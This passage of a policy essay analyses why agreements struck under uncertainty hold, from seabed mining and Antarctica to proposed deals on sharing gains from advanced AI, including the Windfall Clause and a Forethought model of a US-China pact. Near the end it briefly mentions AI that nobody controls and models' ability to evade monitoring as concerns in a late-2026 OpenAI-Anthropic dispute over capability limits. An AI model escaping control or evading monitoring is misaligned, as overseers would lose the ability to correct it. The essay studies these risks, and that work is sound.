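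American regulators have since moved that application forward. Conservation groups sued over it in September 2026, arguing that the regulators had failed to publish the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on a licence to explore and a permit to mine (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, had passed an early stage of review by June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

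Investors may still think deep-sea mining is unlikely to pay off. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it has not broken it. Because it knew in 1982 that its companies could mine the seabed without the International Seabed Authority's help, it could hold out for better terms.

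### Signing before the science is in

Economists have studied the same problem of timing in agreements on pollution. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries should negotiate early, because they are more alike before they learn how pollution affects them, and that better science may even do harm. Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, considered acid rain, where governments may be unsure even of their own costs and benefits, and illustrated a similar idea with two countries.

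Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, set out Na and Shin's model and tested how far its result extends. In an example with three countries, each can cut pollution. A country that cuts by y units pays y²/2, and each unit that anyone cuts is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Governments are indifferent to risk. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself.

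If nobody knows which country is which, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. In a treaty of all three, each cuts by 6, which makes 18 units in total, and

expected payoff = 2 × 18 − 6²/2 = 18.

All three join. If they already know their benefits, the same treaty gives them 0, 18 and 36. The first country would get 10.5 by staying out while the others cut, so it leaves. The second would then get 9.5 in a treaty with the third but 10 with no treaty, so it leaves too. Without a treaty the three get 29 in total, compared with 54 if all had joined.

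This result is fragile. A country that does not know its own benefit expects exactly 18 whether it joins or stays out, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins. A small drawback to membership would therefore break up the treaty. Countries in the model also cannot reconsider. The first country ends up with 0, though it would have had 5.5 without a treaty. A real government in that position could give notice and leave.

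The veil matters less when there are more countries. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with at least four countries, a treaty can keep three members if they sign before learning their benefits and two if they sign afterwards, a small difference in a world of nearly two hundred states. Fujita used somewhat different assumptions in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* and found that timing made no significant difference.

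Side payments can do more than ignorance to support cooperation. Once the three countries know their benefits, they would need payoffs of at least 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to stay in the treaty. These add up to 51 and the treaty produces 54, so the third country can pay the other two enough to stay. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, full knowledge gives a higher total payoff than ignorance when there are ten or more countries and side payments are allowed. Countries that know how much they differ can gain more by cooperating, as long as they can share the gains. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, also reached much more favourable conclusions about learning when they used a more realistic climate model and allowed side payments.

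Countries may be unsure how much pollution harms all of them, rather than who benefits most. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, learning how harmful pollution is always helps, because countries can match their cuts to the damage. The economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph mostly found the opposite, using a model in which a country either pollutes fully or not at all (summarised in Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018, *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*).

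In a simple example, twelve countries each gain 100 by polluting. Each polluter does damage of either 11 or 51 to every country, including itself, and the two levels are equally likely. Treaty members stop polluting only if each one that stops saves the members, taken together, more than the 100 it gives up. At a damage of 51, two members are enough, because each one that stops saves the pair 102. A third member could leave without changing what the other two do, so the treaty keeps only two members. At a damage of 11, it keeps ten. If nobody knows the damage, members go by the average of 31, and the treaty keeps four.

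Countries that learn the damage first therefore have the smallest treaty when pollution is most harmful. If the damage is 51, ten of them pollute, and their joint loss is 10 × (12 × 51 − 100) = 5,120. If it is 11, two pollute and the loss is 64, so the average loss is 2,592. If they sign without knowing the damage, eight pollute and the average loss is 8 × (12 × 31 − 100) = 2,176. Signing early is better in this example, and Kolstad and Ulph found the same for most of the values they considered.

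Risk aversion can reverse this. Cautious governments that don't know the damage give extra weight to the worse case, so a small group will keep cutting emissions even if others leave. That makes leaving safer. If caution shrank the treaty from four members to two, the average loss would rise to 2,720, and the countries would do better to wait until they knew the damage. Ulph and colleagues found that strongly risk-averse countries usually do better by waiting. They suggest this may help explain the long gap between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris agreement, though domestic politics could explain it too.

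### Whether uncertainty mattered

The agreements on Antarctica and the Moon held partly because the parties had little at stake, but low stakes and uncertainty are hard to separate. If one of the seven Antarctic claims contained a deposit worth 70 and nobody knew which, each claim would be worth 10 on average. All seven governments would then agree to suspend their claims if doing so saved each of them 12 in patrols and bases. Norway would regret signing if a survey later found the deposit in its sector, so the stakes would have looked low only because of the uncertainty. But if the deposit were worth 7, Norway would sign even if it knew the deposit was in its sector, and uncertainty would make no difference.

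Antarctica looks more like the second case. Explorers found coal there in 1908, and geologists later found iron ore in the sector Australia claims. No country left the treaty to mine them, because extraction would cost far more than the minerals are worth. Fish and krill, however, can be sold now. The commission that regulates Antarctic fishing decides by consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new protected areas that would restrict fishing.

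The history of the seabed also suggests that stakes mattered more than uncertainty. Industrial countries knew throughout that they had the technology. They quarrelled with the others when mining seemed near and settled when it seemed remote, and the dispute returned when demand for the metals grew. However, the terms also changed in their favour in 1994, so lower stakes do not fully explain the settlement. The best evidence for uncertainty is the race to the Moon, where two rivals with similar chances of getting there first both gave up the right to claim it.

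Some agreements have lasted without a veil of uncertainty. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. The Americans and Russians owned the islands where the seals bred, and they gave a share of the skins as compensation to the countries that gave up hunting. Everyone knew who was paying whom, yet the arrangement lasted, with a break around the Second World War, until 1984–85. By then coastal states had gained control over much wider waters and the Bering Sea ecosystem had changed sharply. Young uses the case to illustrate how a simple regime can collapse if it cannot adapt.

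Levy and colleagues similarly expect regimes with procedures for revising their rules to cope better with change. The Antarctic parties, for example, replaced a mining convention with a mining ban in three years. But a power to revise can also keep governments from joining. The United States objected in 1982 that a conference could change the seabed rules without its consent, so revising by agreement, as the Antarctic parties do, is probably safer.

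Mutual monitoring helps when the parties fear secret cheating. Antarctic inspectors can visit any station, but the Outer Space Treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite before launch. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing an anti-satellite nuclear weapon, which the treaty would forbid it to place in orbit. Russia denied this, and other governments had no agreed way to check. Monitoring would not have helped the seabed convention, because The Metals Company applied openly to a government that had never joined.

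## Proposals to agree on rules before advanced AI, 2016 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to claim the Moon when either might still have reached it first. Since 2016 several writers have argued that the world is in a similar position with advanced AI. Whoever builds it may become immensely rich or powerful, but nobody yet knows who that will be, so everyone has a reason to agree on terms now. Most of these writers want people to agree on how to divide the gains. Only a few of their proposals concern rules for making later decisions, which is what Buchanan and Tullock had in mind.

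### Insurance against an unknown winner

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) sets out an early version of the argument. They first drafted it in 2016 and published it in a book in 2020. The paper is about how the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human mental abilities, should change policy for people of any political outlook.

Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most people also value extra wealth less the more they have, so they would rather have a sure share of the gains than a small chance of a fortune. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains would generally be to people's advantage. They applied the same reasoning to power, and wanted everyone to keep some guaranteed power or rights. Most people would rather be certain of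 controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none, although both come to one life on average.

Bostrom and colleagues called this situation a veil of ignorance and quoted Rawls, but the people in it know who they are, so it is really a veil of uncertainty. Some people are also less uncertain about their future position than others because, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged, some places are less likely to build the technology.

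The insurance might be cheap if the economy grew large enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. It would have to be 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 world economy, which takes about six doublings. Even a country fairly confident of winning might accept the scheme, because it would keep 95 per cent of its income. In an extreme case, they thought, it might hardly matter whether a very rich state gave away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of its income, as long as it gave something.

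How much insurance the rich would accept depends on how AI reshuffles wealth. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish a lottery in which richer people hold more tickets from one in which everyone draws a name from an urn and takes that person's position. Suppose one man owns 91 units and nine other people own 1 each. If they all draw from the urn, each has a one in ten chance of getting the 91, and anyone averse to risk would prefer a guaranteed 10 units. Suppose instead that AI will give all 100 units to one of them, with each person's chance proportional to their present wealth. The rich man has a 91 per cent chance of winning, and if he values wealth by its square root, he will give up the gamble only for about 83 units or more. The others would accept very little, so the ten could still agree, but they would end up nearly as unequal as they are now.

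### A promise made before the profits exist

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract for sharing the gains, in which a firm promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. In the illustrative version, the firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of any profit between that level and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that. A firm with profits of 2 per cent of world output would donate about a tenth of them. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm profitable enough to owe anything.

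O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted people to discuss these terms while economic circumstances were "calm", before some firms were much richer and everyone else resented them. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated what an early promise might cost. In their example, a firm with one chance in a hundred of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards would owe about $488 billion a year if it succeeded. Allowing for the odds and the long delay, they put the cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million. At their discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the figure should be nearer $1 billion, but either amount is tiny compared with what the firm might eventually pay.

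Timing also matters in law, because American courts judge a company's gifts by their expected cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. A firm that waited until its windfall was near would find the clause much harder to justify to its shareholders.

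The clause does not insure the firms that sign it, because the winner's money goes to humanity at large and a firm that loses the race gets nothing special from it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to sign for other reasons, such as pleasing customers, attracting researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and reducing the risk that governments will tax them heavily or seize them. A firm might have these reasons even if it were certain to win. To insure themselves, rival firms would have to promise each other shares of their profits. If three firms had equal chances of being the one to earn 90, and each owned a third of the other two, each would be sure of 30. Competition authorities might regard them as a cartel, however.

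The clause could still affect how firms compete. Suppose two firms are racing for a prize of 100 and each has an even chance. One of them can raise its chance to 60 per cent by skipping safety tests, but it then expects to lose 8 from accidents. Without a clause, skipping the tests adds 10 to its expected winnings, which is more than the 8 it expects to lose, so it skips them. If the winner has to donate half the prize, skipping the tests adds only 5, so the firm does them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the clause as a way to make such a race safer, and finds two obstacles. Firms need a reason to join, and they must believe that the others will pay. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that the clause could also make a race worse if the winning firm's chief executive controls where the money goes, because an executive who wanted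 to run the world's largest charity would have another reason to hurry.

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. In 2020, AABoyles asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*. Forecasters gave it a final chance of 1 per cent, and the question resolved as "No". Signing would have cost firms little in expectation, so their reluctance is some evidence that uncertainty about who will win is not enough to make them agree. But outsiders may also have had little reason to value the promise, because the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks it, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*.

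Related plans have moved ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, has researched the design of a Windfall Trust, a fund that would belong to everyone on Earth and start by paying the most economically vulnerable people. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was in early talks about giving the United States government a 5 per cent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government …*, wrote that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested the same idea for the other leading firms.

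If all the firms took part, American public funds would own 5 per cent of whichever one won, so nobody would need to predict the winner. The rest of the world would have no such insurance. The company made the offer as political pressure on it was rising, so the offer may owe little to uncertainty about who will win.

### Sharing with a rival

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tied the argument more closely to timing. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and brings a great deal of technological progress in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse asked which of the resulting problems people could leave for a later superintelligent AI to solve. They argued that people could not put off agreements that depend on not knowing who will hold power.

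The main example is a deal in which the United States and China each promise, if they win the race to superintelligence, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A cautious government would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, gives a numerical example of such a deal between two countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, and will end up with 10,000 units. The other will fall to 1. Both countries agree on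 the odds, and both value resources by order of magnitude, so a rise from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

The model represents this by letting the utility of r units be the base-10 logarithm of r, which makes 10,000 units worth 4 and 1 unit worth 0. If the United States has a probability p of winning, then

expected utility for the United States = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p,

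and its certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 4p. China's is 10 to the power 4(1 − p). At even odds each is 10², or 100 units, so either country would give up the race for a guarantee of anything more than 100. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as if they raced. The remaining 9,800 are the surplus from a deal, which they can divide however they like.

| Chance that the US wins | Certainty equivalent, US | Certainty equivalent, China | Surplus from a deal |
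|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both countries do better under some deal than by racing as long as neither is certain to win, but the terms become more lopsided as the odds move away from even. An even split of 5,000 each is better for both than racing if the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. At 99 per cent, the United States would insist on at least 91 per cent of the total, but China would still do better to accept a small share than to race for a 1 per cent chance of winning.

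### What waiting costs

The surplus falls faster the further the odds move from even, so news about the race reduces it on average. Suppose the American chance is 70 per cent and a test next year is equally likely to move it to 90 or 50 per cent. These figures average 70, as they must if both countries' estimates are sensible, because a country that expected the odds to move in its favour would already have raised its estimate. The surplus would rise by 447 units, from 9,353 to 9,800, if the chance fell to 50 per cent, and drop by 3,337 if it rose to 90. By waiting for the test, the two countries would therefore lose an average of 1,445 units.

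The same thing happened to Hirshleifer's farmers, who could no longer insure each other after the forecast. In Forethought's model it happens from any starting odds, because a shift towards even odds always adds less to the surplus than an equal shift away from them removes.

Forethought finds that the country that is behind prefers to sign now rather than wait in the hope that the odds will swing back. Suppose that, whenever the countries sign, each gets its certainty equivalent plus half of the surplus. If they sign now, at 70 per cent, the United States gets 5,308 units and China 4,692. If they wait for the test, the United States will get either 6,989 or 5,000, and China either 3,011 or 5,000. Given that both dislike risk, waiting is worth the same as a certain 5,912 units to the United States and a certain 3,880 to China. So the United States prefers to wait and China prefers to sign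 now.

The United States gains from waiting because news that it is further ahead would greatly improve its bargaining position, while bad news would weaken it only slightly. But China can make signing now more attractive by offering the United States 6,000 units and keeping 4,000, which gives both more than they expect from waiting. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to sign as early as possible, whatever the odds, provided they can make such an offer and trust each other to keep to it.

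The veil leads people to agree by making their prospects alike, but two further kinds of deal in the paper depend on people being different. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units in good times and 10 in bad times, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie is indifferent to risk, but Bob has logarithmic utility, so he would accept about 32 units for certain in place of the gamble (his certainty equivalent). If Bob promises Annie 30 units in good times and she promises him 8 in bad times, her average rises from 55 to 66 and his certainty equivalent rises to about 35.5. If Annie disliked risk as much as Bob does, they could not gain from this kind of trade.

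People can also make deals that depend on what they later learn about morality. Suppose Ava and Ben will each have 50 units whether or not a certain moral theory is true. Ava believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, and that each unit could then do a hundred times as much good. Ben does not care whether it is true. Ava can promise Ben 6 of her units if the theory turns out false, in return for all 50 of his if it turns out true. Ben's average rises from 50 to 50.4, and the good Ava expects to do nearly doubles. Someone would have to decide whether the theory was true, and Forethought suggests that both of them might trust an AI system to judge. That seems optimistic for a question philosophers have argued over for centuries, and whoever chose the system and worded the question would greatly influence the answer.

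### Deciding before people are ready

Forethought's main worry about all these deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. They might later see that they should have refused a deal even at the odds they faced, which is different from regretting a fair bet they happened to lose. Someone might sell her claim to future resources because she cannot imagine needing more than she has, and later think of many good uses for them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

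Forethought therefore proposes several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. Society could cap the share of their future resources that people may promise away, for example at 10 per cent. Deals could expire, or the parties could name grounds for voiding them, such as a finding by a later AI model that one side had badly misjudged the terms. Societies could also ban some uses of resources gained through these deals, such as building weapons.

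Capping the share may sacrifice less of the benefit than it seems to. Suppose the two powers have even odds of winning and agree to share only a tenth of the winner's 10,000 units. The winner ends up with 9,500 and the loser with 501. For each country, that prospect is worth as much as a certain 2,182 units, compared with 100 if they race and 5,000 if they split everything. In this example, sharing a tenth of the prize brings more than two-fifths of the gain from sharing all of it, because the first few hundred units matter most to a loser. The countries would also have committed much less to a judgment they might regret.

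Forethought suggests that the two countries might at first divide only the resources they could use within twenty years, and promise to renegotiate before that period ended. It compares this to the Antarctic Treaty, whose signatories allowed for a review after thirty years. But if one country is far ahead by then, the new terms will reflect its lead, and the other will lose most of the protection the first agreement gave it against falling behind. Both countries also have a reason to race for the lead as the expiry date approaches, which could destroy the first agreement before it expires.

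It is also hard to set rules for when a deal can be voided, because whoever loses from it will want to call it a mistake. A judge would have to consider only what the parties could have known when they signed. Forethought notes that courts already release people from contracts for duress or serious error, but not for ordinary poor judgment. A broader standard would protect more people from their own bad decisions, but it would also make every promise less reliable, which would defeat the purpose of signing early.

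The paper drew some sceptical replies. One reader of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Some readers would rather have the United States and China build a superintelligence together, aligned to what is good. Others answered that two governments able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build one until people broadly accept that they know how to do it safely. Because this second suggestion would restrict both countries, neither would have to decide now how much of the future the other should own.

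Another reply was that people might not need to sign anything beforehand. On reflection, the lucky might pay the unlucky what they would have promised earlier, as if everyone had bought insurance. A winner would then have to ask what he would have agreed to before he knew his position, which is the kind of question Harsanyi and Rawls asked. Some winners might pay because of the answer, but Buchanan and Tullock's argument was meant to work for people who would not, and such people have to sign while they are still uncertain.

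### Workers who may lose their place

The same reasoning applies to individuals' incomes and status. A well-paid lawyer can usually expect to stay well paid, but if AI does legal work better and more cheaply, her present salary will be a poor guide to her future one. Property and shares may also change value sharply. The more change she expects, the more she should think of herself as someone who could end up anywhere in society. In the extreme case, she has the same chance of being anyone, as in Harsanyi's thought experiment, so it would be in her own interest to make every position tolerable.

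People well short of that extreme may want some protection but not complete equality. Suppose half of a society earns 80 and the other half 20, and the lawyer, who earns 80, has logarithmic utility. She will support splitting all incomes equally, at 50 each, only if she thinks her chance of falling to 20 is above 34 per cent. She will support a smaller transfer, which taxes high earners by 10 and raises low incomes to 30, if she thinks that chance is 25 per cent. Under moderate uncertainty, she would therefore support a safety net but not equality. Most of the student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments also chose a guaranteed minimum.

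People who live on large, diversified investments may not expect to lose their position. If they believe AI will raise the return on what they own, the prospect of great change makes them more confident of staying rich and gives them less reason to pay for anyone else's security. People can expect the world to change greatly without being unsure of their own place in it. The urn and the lottery in Bostrom's paper bring equally dramatic changes, but only the urn makes the rich man uncertain enough to accept an equal share.

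Some people extend the argument to nations and species. A leading country that may lose its position has a reason to treat weaker countries well, and humans, who may one day live alongside more capable AI, would have a reason to treat animals better. Treating the weaker well works as insurance only if whoever becomes more powerful is bound by the arrangement or at least follows the precedent. A farmer who stops mistreating his pigs gets no promise from a future AI in return, though he may still have excellent moral reasons to stop.

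### Rules and shares

Most of these proposals divide resources. This is true of the insurance scheme, the 5 per cent stake, the split between the United States and China, and the private trades. The Windfall Clause is closer to a rule because it works like a tax schedule, applying for decades to any firm that signs, but it too only settles who pays. In Forethought's model, nothing after the race makes up for losing it, whereas wins and losses under a voting rule can even out over many decisions.

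Buchanan and Tullock also required the consent of everyone affected. Forethought argues for early deals on the grounds that they benefit the parties and hurt nobody else, but if two governments divide all future resources between them, every other country has to live with the result. Those countries might well prefer this to a world under a single power, but they would surely prefer a deal that included them.

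A few proposals set rules rather than divide resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody should send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time or without widespread approval. This would leave the allocation of the stars to a later and perhaps wiser decision. Forethought's idea is that the two powers should grow in step, each able to respond if the other pulls ahead. This is also closer to a constitution than to a division of resources, since it limits what either may do without fixing how much each will finally have.

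The proposal that best matches the 1962 claim is a rule against seizing power within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no person or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. They argue that as it becomes clearer who could gain such power through AI, those people will do more to keep and extend their power, and it will be too late to restrict them.

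Most citizens do not need a veil to support this rule, because they know they will never be the ones in control. Uncertainty matters for the likely winners, as in Dougherty's simulations of voting rules. Suppose that ruling alone is worth 100 to an ambitious official, living under another ruler is worth −10, and constitutional government is worth 0. If someone is bound to seize power without the rule, an official with probability p of being that person can expect 100p − 10(1 − p) without the rule and 0 with it. The official therefore supports the rule only if p is below one-eleventh, or about 9 per cent. Twenty officials with equal chances would all vote for it. If there were only three, each would have a one-in-three chance and would vote against it, even though none of them knew who would win. All three would support it only if living under another ruler were worth less than −50 to them.

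## Whether uncertainty about AI would produce agreement on rules

Even if nobody knows who will gain from AI, the parties may not agree on rules. Three ambitious officials with equal chances of seizing power, for example, can still vote down a rule that would protect them from one another. Agreement also depends on how much the parties fear losing and whether they would trust the winner to keep a promise.

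### Who can already see their place

The leading AI companies know more about their own position than anyone else does. In December 2026, Anthropic published figures for three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, notes that the November model scored well above the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's figures, published two weeks earlier, also included an unreleased model.

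Private knowledge of this kind can prevent a deal. In Forethought's model, the winner of a race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, and each side would refuse an even split if it thought its own chance of winning was above about 92 per cent. Suppose one side privately learns that its chance is either 95 per cent or 5 per cent, and the other side knows only that the two are equally likely. The first side will accept an even split only if its chance is 5 per cent. The other side can work this out, so it should refuse the split whenever the first side is willing to accept it. If the two possible chances were instead 80 and 20 per cent, the first side would accept in either case and the deal would still go ahead.

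Between countries, the chances look uneven, but not too uneven for agreement. Both companies are American, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so American officials have some reason to put their country's chance above even. But an advantage in chips may matter less than it seems. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind its models. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. If clever design matters that much, a country with fewer chips could still catch up. An American chance of 70 or 80 per cent would be well within the range in which both countries prefer an even split to a race.

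Ordinary people know much less about how they will fare, yet they can often tell which rule would suit them. Forethought considers two ways a government might hand out newly valuable resources, such as shares of the Sun's energy or rights to other stars. It could auction them, as the United States auctions radio frequencies, or give every citizen an equal claim. A billionaire and a bus driver may have no idea what a star will be worth, but both can see that an auction favours the billionaire, because twice as much money buys twice as many stars. They would have similar prospects only if AI might wipe out the billionaire's fortune or make the bus driver rich before the auction.

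### How confident and how cautious the rivals are

Forethought assumed that both countries have logarithmic utility, and the case for a deal weakens quickly if they are less cautious than that.

| How each side values resources | Sure amount worth as much as racing at even odds | Surplus from a deal | Own chance above which it refuses an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their logarithm | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
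| By their square root | 2,550 | 4,900 | 70% |
| In proportion to their amount | 5,000 | None | 50% |

With square-root utility, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 1 and an even split is worth √5,000, or about 70.7. A side that puts its own chance at p therefore refuses to split when

100p + 1 × (1 − p) > 70.7,

which means when p is above about 70 per cent.

The two sides may disagree about the odds. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and China puts its own at 60, so that at least one of them is too optimistic. With logarithmic utility, they would need only about 1,800 units between them to give up the race, and both would prefer an even split of the total to racing. With square-root utility, the United States would want 6,432 units and China 3,648. Together these come to 10,080, slightly more than there is to share, so both would agree to race.

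If only one side is cautious, a deal is still possible, but on worse terms for the cautious side. At even odds, a country that values resources in proportion to their amount would want just over 5,000 units to give up the race. A cautious rival with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 100, so the first country could ask for nearly 9,900.

Governments probably come closest to the logarithmic case. The first few hundred units might decide whether a country keeps its independence, while doubling an already enormous share adds little to its safety. But the officials who negotiate may prefer to gamble if they expect to lose office for signing away half the future.

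Companies are a harder case because an investor who owns shares in all the leading firms will do well whichever wins, so he already has the insurance that a deal between them would provide. He would want each firm to maximise its expected profit, which puts it in the bottom row of the table, where sharing brings no gain. This may partly explain why firms have shown so little interest in windfall clauses. Founders would gain more from such insurance if their fortune and life's work are in a single company.

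The table fits people with ideological aims least well, because they may care who else has power as well as how much they have. A movement might value controlling everything at 100 and losing at 0, but value half at only 40 because a system it hates would survive in the other half. It would refuse an even split whenever its chance of winning was above 40 per cent, and two such movements with even odds would both choose to fight. Forethought argues that someone unsure which values are right should instead prefer a future with at least two systems, since people could then compare them and leave the worse one.

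### Danger to the winner

Uncertainty about who will win an AI race does not change what people value, and they can still disagree about how AI will behave. Disagreement about AI's behavior could matter a great deal, because some people think a race would endanger whoever won it. Bostrom and colleagues worried that hurrying rivals would spend less on safety research and refuse to wait while others tested ways to control the AI.

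Suppose a race could end with AI that nobody controls, which would leave both countries with 1 unit, and that a deal would remove this risk by letting them go slowly. With logarithmic utility, a country that was certain to beat the other would still accept an even split if it thought the risk was above 7.5 per cent. It would accept as little as 1,585 units if it thought the risk was 20 per cent, but would demand at least 9,120 if it thought the risk was 1 per cent.

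This is a strong argument for agreement, and it doesn't depend on a veil of uncertainty, since the country knows that it would win. But two governments with the same prospects may estimate the danger very differently, as Ana and Ben did with the harmful projects in their irrigation association. They would have to settle that disagreement with evidence about AI. A government that thought the danger was 1 per cent might also suspect a weaker rival of exaggerating it.

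### The dispute over a yardstick in late 2026

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that agreeing on such a rule can be hard even when both sides say they want one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

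OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to rise as safety methods improved, and companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

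Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but said that perplexity had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies first pretrain a model, teaching it to predict enormous amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures only the pretraining stage.

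凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. A third, GPT-4.5, had a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower index score, 137 to 149. A limit based on pretraining would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

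Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its training to make a model's pretraining score look worse without making the model weaker. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. He proposed also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

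Judging by the published texts, the two sides disagree about how a rule would work. Both companies want to understand and monitor their models before making them much more capable, and neither text shows that its author chose a position to favour his own company. Evidence can narrow such a disagreement. Kaplan's comparison of the four models already does, because a limit that stops the weaker model first is hard to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supported publishing the scores but had also objected that they miss at least half the picture.

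The choice of measure still favours some companies over others. A company that is unusually good at pretraining would reach a limit on perplexity sooner than one that gets more from reinforcement learning. Each company presumably knows where its strength lies, and therefore which measure to ask for. Basing the limit on several measures would make it harder to favour one company, but the companies would then have to agree on how much weight to give each measure.

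Agreement on AI rules has so far been mainly on general terms. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI post, calls the post's principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but the history of the seabed negotiations suggests that the real bargaining will start when someone proposes a specific figure.

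### Promises the winner could break

A country with a decisive strategic advantage has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought accepts this and looks for arrangements that would either keep anyone from gaining such an advantage or bind in advance whoever gains it.

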